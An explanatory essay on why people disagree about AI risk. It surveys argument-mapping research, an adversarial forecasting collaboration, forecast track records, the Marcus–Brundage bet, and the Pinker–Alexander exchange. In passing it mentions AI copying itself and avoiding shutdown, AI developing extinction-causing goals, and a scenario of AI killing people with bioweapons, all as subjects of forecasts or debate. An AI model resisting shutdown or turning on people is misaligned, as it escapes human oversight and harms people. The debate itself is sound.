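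People who reach opposite conclusions about AI may still agree on most of the premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the disputed premises in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading AI researchers, executives and critics. The first version of the paper sorted premises into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral judgements. A September 2026 revision separates forecasts from facts and covers nearly 500 episodes.

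One comparison is between Yann LeCun, who thinks people can manage the dangers of AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Their arguments conflict at seven points, but four of these conflicts would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Two other disagreements don't depend on that question. They are about whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success in countering new technologies is any guide when there may be no second chance.

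Language models did nearly all of this work. DeepSeek and Claude each summarised what a guest had said about AI's risks, then broke the summary into conclusions and premises. GPT-4.1 compared their versions and made the final decision. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for conflicting premises and assessed which conflicts would remain if the others were resolved.

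On extinction, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. On jobs only 37% did, and on human relationships 26%, so many guests who sounded opposed were making compatible claims. The independent disagreements had these sources:

| Source of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Present or past facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
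| Values and definitions | 15% | 7% | 40% |

Causal claims are prominent in all three debates, although forecasts divide people more on jobs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expect AI to eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the economy will correct the damage without help. Research can narrow that kind of disagreement, but it can do much less to settle whether a relationship with a chatbot counts as real.

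The reliance on language models is a weakness. For 76% of conclusions, the models supplied at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries that the models had written, so they could not have caught mistakes in the summaries. They also did not check the conflicts that the models later found and sorted. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of people who argue about AI.

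Two people can apply the same method to their own dispute without any software. Each writes down their conclusion and the premises behind it, including the obvious ones, then marks which of the other's premises they reject. For each premise they reject, they ask whether accepting it would change their own conclusion. If it wouldn't, the two can stop arguing about that premise.

A single probability can also hide what people disagree about. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a risk. Someone who puts a risk at 20% may have plenty of evidence on both sides or almost none on either. A little new evidence is likely to change their estimate much only if they had almost none before.

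### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opposing researchers jointly design a decisive test of their dispute, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The best-known attempt to do this for AI was a search for future events that could serve as tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in spring 2023 considering how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

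Eleven participants were concerned about this risk and eleven thought it very low. The institute calls the second group sceptics, but they were sceptical of the danger, not of AI's abilities. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their view of the risk. Most of these would be answered by 2030.

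| Median answer | Low-risk group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes very severe harm within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

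The groups barely converged, and not all of the movement came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain their continued disagreement.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That change is small, but a much larger one is hard to achieve because it would require very strong evidence. A 0.10% chance of catastrophe means odds of 1 to 999, and a 25% chance means odds of 1 to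 3. To move someone from 0.10% to 25%, evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Evidence only 10 times as likely would raise the forecast to about 1%.

The two groups mainly disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Near-term progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux, so arguing about the latest benchmark is probably not a good way to settle whether AI is dangerous.

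The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the low-risk group wanted real demonstrations. Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as support for their finding that causal beliefs and forecasts, not morals, divide people on AI risk. But they classify disagreement about what counts as good evidence as a disagreement about values, so their scheme could easily understate this part of the dispute.

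Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff and other effective altruists suggested the concerned participants. The organisers also chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with extreme views may be harder to persuade than most. For both groups, one of the more informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks people would mostly treat their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though following them may also reflect a wish to fit in.

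### How the forecasts have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 shorter-term questions that have been answered since. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

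Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, so the people who had underestimated AI were not simply bad forecasters. The results also do not show which side of the extinction debate to trust, because accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

In 2025 the institute started a larger panel, LEAP, which answers new questions regularly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. An OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem about a year later, and Claude then helped prove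 the Riemann hypothesis in November. A 60% forecast is not bad for an event that happened, but if the experts had spread that chance evenly over the years, they would have given each year only about 4%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared a range of forecasts with events. He admits that he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters on the panel expected AI systems to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the systems reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic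 growth.

Todd has long argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, though readers can check his figures. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress in 2025 would also have been too low on mathematics, coding and revenue together, so the three misses are closer to one mistake than three. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different survey that did better. The survey's median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, although they were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

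Some enthusiasts expected too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and grades it mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, although a different OpenAI model solved one nine months after his deadline. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the forecast in the project's own scenario, "AI 2027", but that AI was speeding up AI research less than forecast.

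Forecasting surveys can also mislead through their wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. The critic titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two are different, since an expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to disagree. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries a corrected description.

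### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A bet makes two people agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of one. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI systems can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
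| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage wins, Gary Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. The tasks may not need ten entirely separate systems, and each should be possible for a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

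Brundage risks ten dollars for every one that Marcus risks, so on the money alone he should take the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. If success on each task were independent, he would have to think each task had about an 89% chance of success. Marcus reveals much less about his own estimate, because the same odds are good for anyone who thinks Brundage's chance is below 91%. The money is also a weaker incentive than it seems, because both men promised to donate their own stake whatever happens, and winning only decides which charity receives it.

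The judges will rule after the end of 2027, so the bet has no official score yet. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that was almost two years ago, and AI has since made great progress on some tasks. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups suggests that AI can now handle the mathematical translation, although the clarified terms require success on 20 papers out of 20. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI often completes very large software jobs when the results are easy to check, but says its high-reliability performance is likely to lag far behind, which matters because the bet requires code that is reliably free of bugs.

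Video games look harder. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the model can pick up almost any new game in an afternoon.

A bet settles only what its wording covers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely as important as many discoveries that have won Nobel prizes, but there is no Nobel prize for mathematics. The bet requires "little or no human involvement", and Levent Alpöge guided Claude. OpenAI's model needed less help with many of its results, so the judges might accept one of those. They will also have to decide whether a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer, which prize juries disagree about every year.

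Marcus wins the bet if AI fails at just three of the ten tasks. AI could prove great theorems, write sound legal briefs and translate any proof, and Brundage would still lose if it wrote mediocre novels and screenplays and could not learn a new game quickly. A reader of the original post objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries require more than AGI, since very few people can produce them. A win for Marcus would therefore not show that AI is weak. A win for Brundage would not show that AI could do most office jobs either, because hardly any of the tasks resembles office work.

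Other bets have the same problem. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the two bettors defined a crash by revenue thresholds, including annual revenue below $400 million for Anthropic, and admitted that these only approximate one. The bettor who doubted a crash still gave the other side a 4% chance of winning, mostly because a company might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil.

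### Joint statements by opponents

Opponents can also write down what they agree on. In April 2025, "AI 2027" described a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. The same month, "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. In July, authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

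The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with them, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought that in 2029 it might still be unable to book flights reliably. They agreed that nobody had solved the alignment problem, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should be more open, and that a rapid advance in secret would be dangerous.

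They still disagreed about how well benchmark scores predict performance in real work, and about what happens once AI can do AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything people can.

The statement is useful because it separates policies that both sides support from forecasts they dispute. A government that wants independent audits of AI companies doesn't need to decide first whose forecast for 2035 is right. But both sides can agree and still be wrong. The authors also agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently. Less than a year after they published this, an unreleased OpenAI model was producing new mathematics largely on its own. They may still be right about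 laboratory science, but both sides were too cautious about mathematics.

Their agreement about the near future also makes the larger dispute harder to settle, because events that both sides expect don't support one view over the other. The authors planned to look for early measurements that would distinguish their two futures. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and warn that someone committed to one worldview has trouble understanding another. Some of the shared language, such as the statement that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, is also vague enough to suit almost anyone.

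### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and gave four arguments against fears of superintelligence. Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker answered him on 23 November. Their exchange mixes arguments about evidence with remarks about each other.

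Pinker first argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any intelligent system, he writes, is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes this argument in full before answering it. Alexander says he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but sees no reason for it to do so just below human ability. He also points out that AI models better at translation tend to be better at writing poems and forecasting politics, which suggests something like general intelligence.

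Alexander then goes through Pinker's record. In 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but they did. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander overstates his case when he treats this as another prediction of a standstill, because Pinker doubted only that improvement would be exponential. But the length of software task that AI can complete has since grown roughly exponentially, so even this milder claim has held up badly.

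The evidence clearly favours Alexander on whether AI keeps getting more capable. It is weaker against Pinker's point about observation and experiment. Mathematicians can prove theorems by thought alone, so AI's success in mathematics is little evidence of how quickly it could learn things that require a laboratory. A system can also become more capable without aiming to harm anyone.

Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. These are large numbers for an event with no precedent, and it is fair to ask what supports them. Todd reports that the scenario's authors judge AI to have developed at 70% to 90% of the speed they described. This supports their view of the pace of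 progress, but not the part about extermination, which nothing has yet tested.

Pinker also remarks that 2027 is only about six weeks away and that the authors had called it the most likely year, though he adds that their median dates were later. In the scenario, AI reaches superhuman ability around 2027, but the killing described in the passage Pinker quotes happens in mid-2030. A reader could think the authors had predicted human extinction for the following year.

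The personal remarks should be judged separately from the arguments. Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and admits that he proposed the debate to read Pinker's words back to him and watch him squirm, not to seek truth. Pinker had apologised for any offence his social media posts gave but denied attacking anyone personally. If Pinker has misrepresented people, readers should check his summaries of their views against the originals, but this would not refute his argument about experiments. Similarly, Alexander has a reputation invested in "AI 2027", but that does not refute his argument about scaling, and Pinker's failed predictions do not settle whether AI would kill anyone.

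Letters had one advantage over a debate, because Pinker and Alexander could quote each other's exact words and readers could look them up. But each also chose which points to answer, and there was no judge. They could make more progress by agreeing on a question to be settled by a set date. Pinker thinks the need for experiments limits what intelligence can achieve, and Alexander thinks it is much less of a limit. Each could estimate how many years of laboratory work and human trials an AI system would need to develop a new drug, and later see whose figure was closer.
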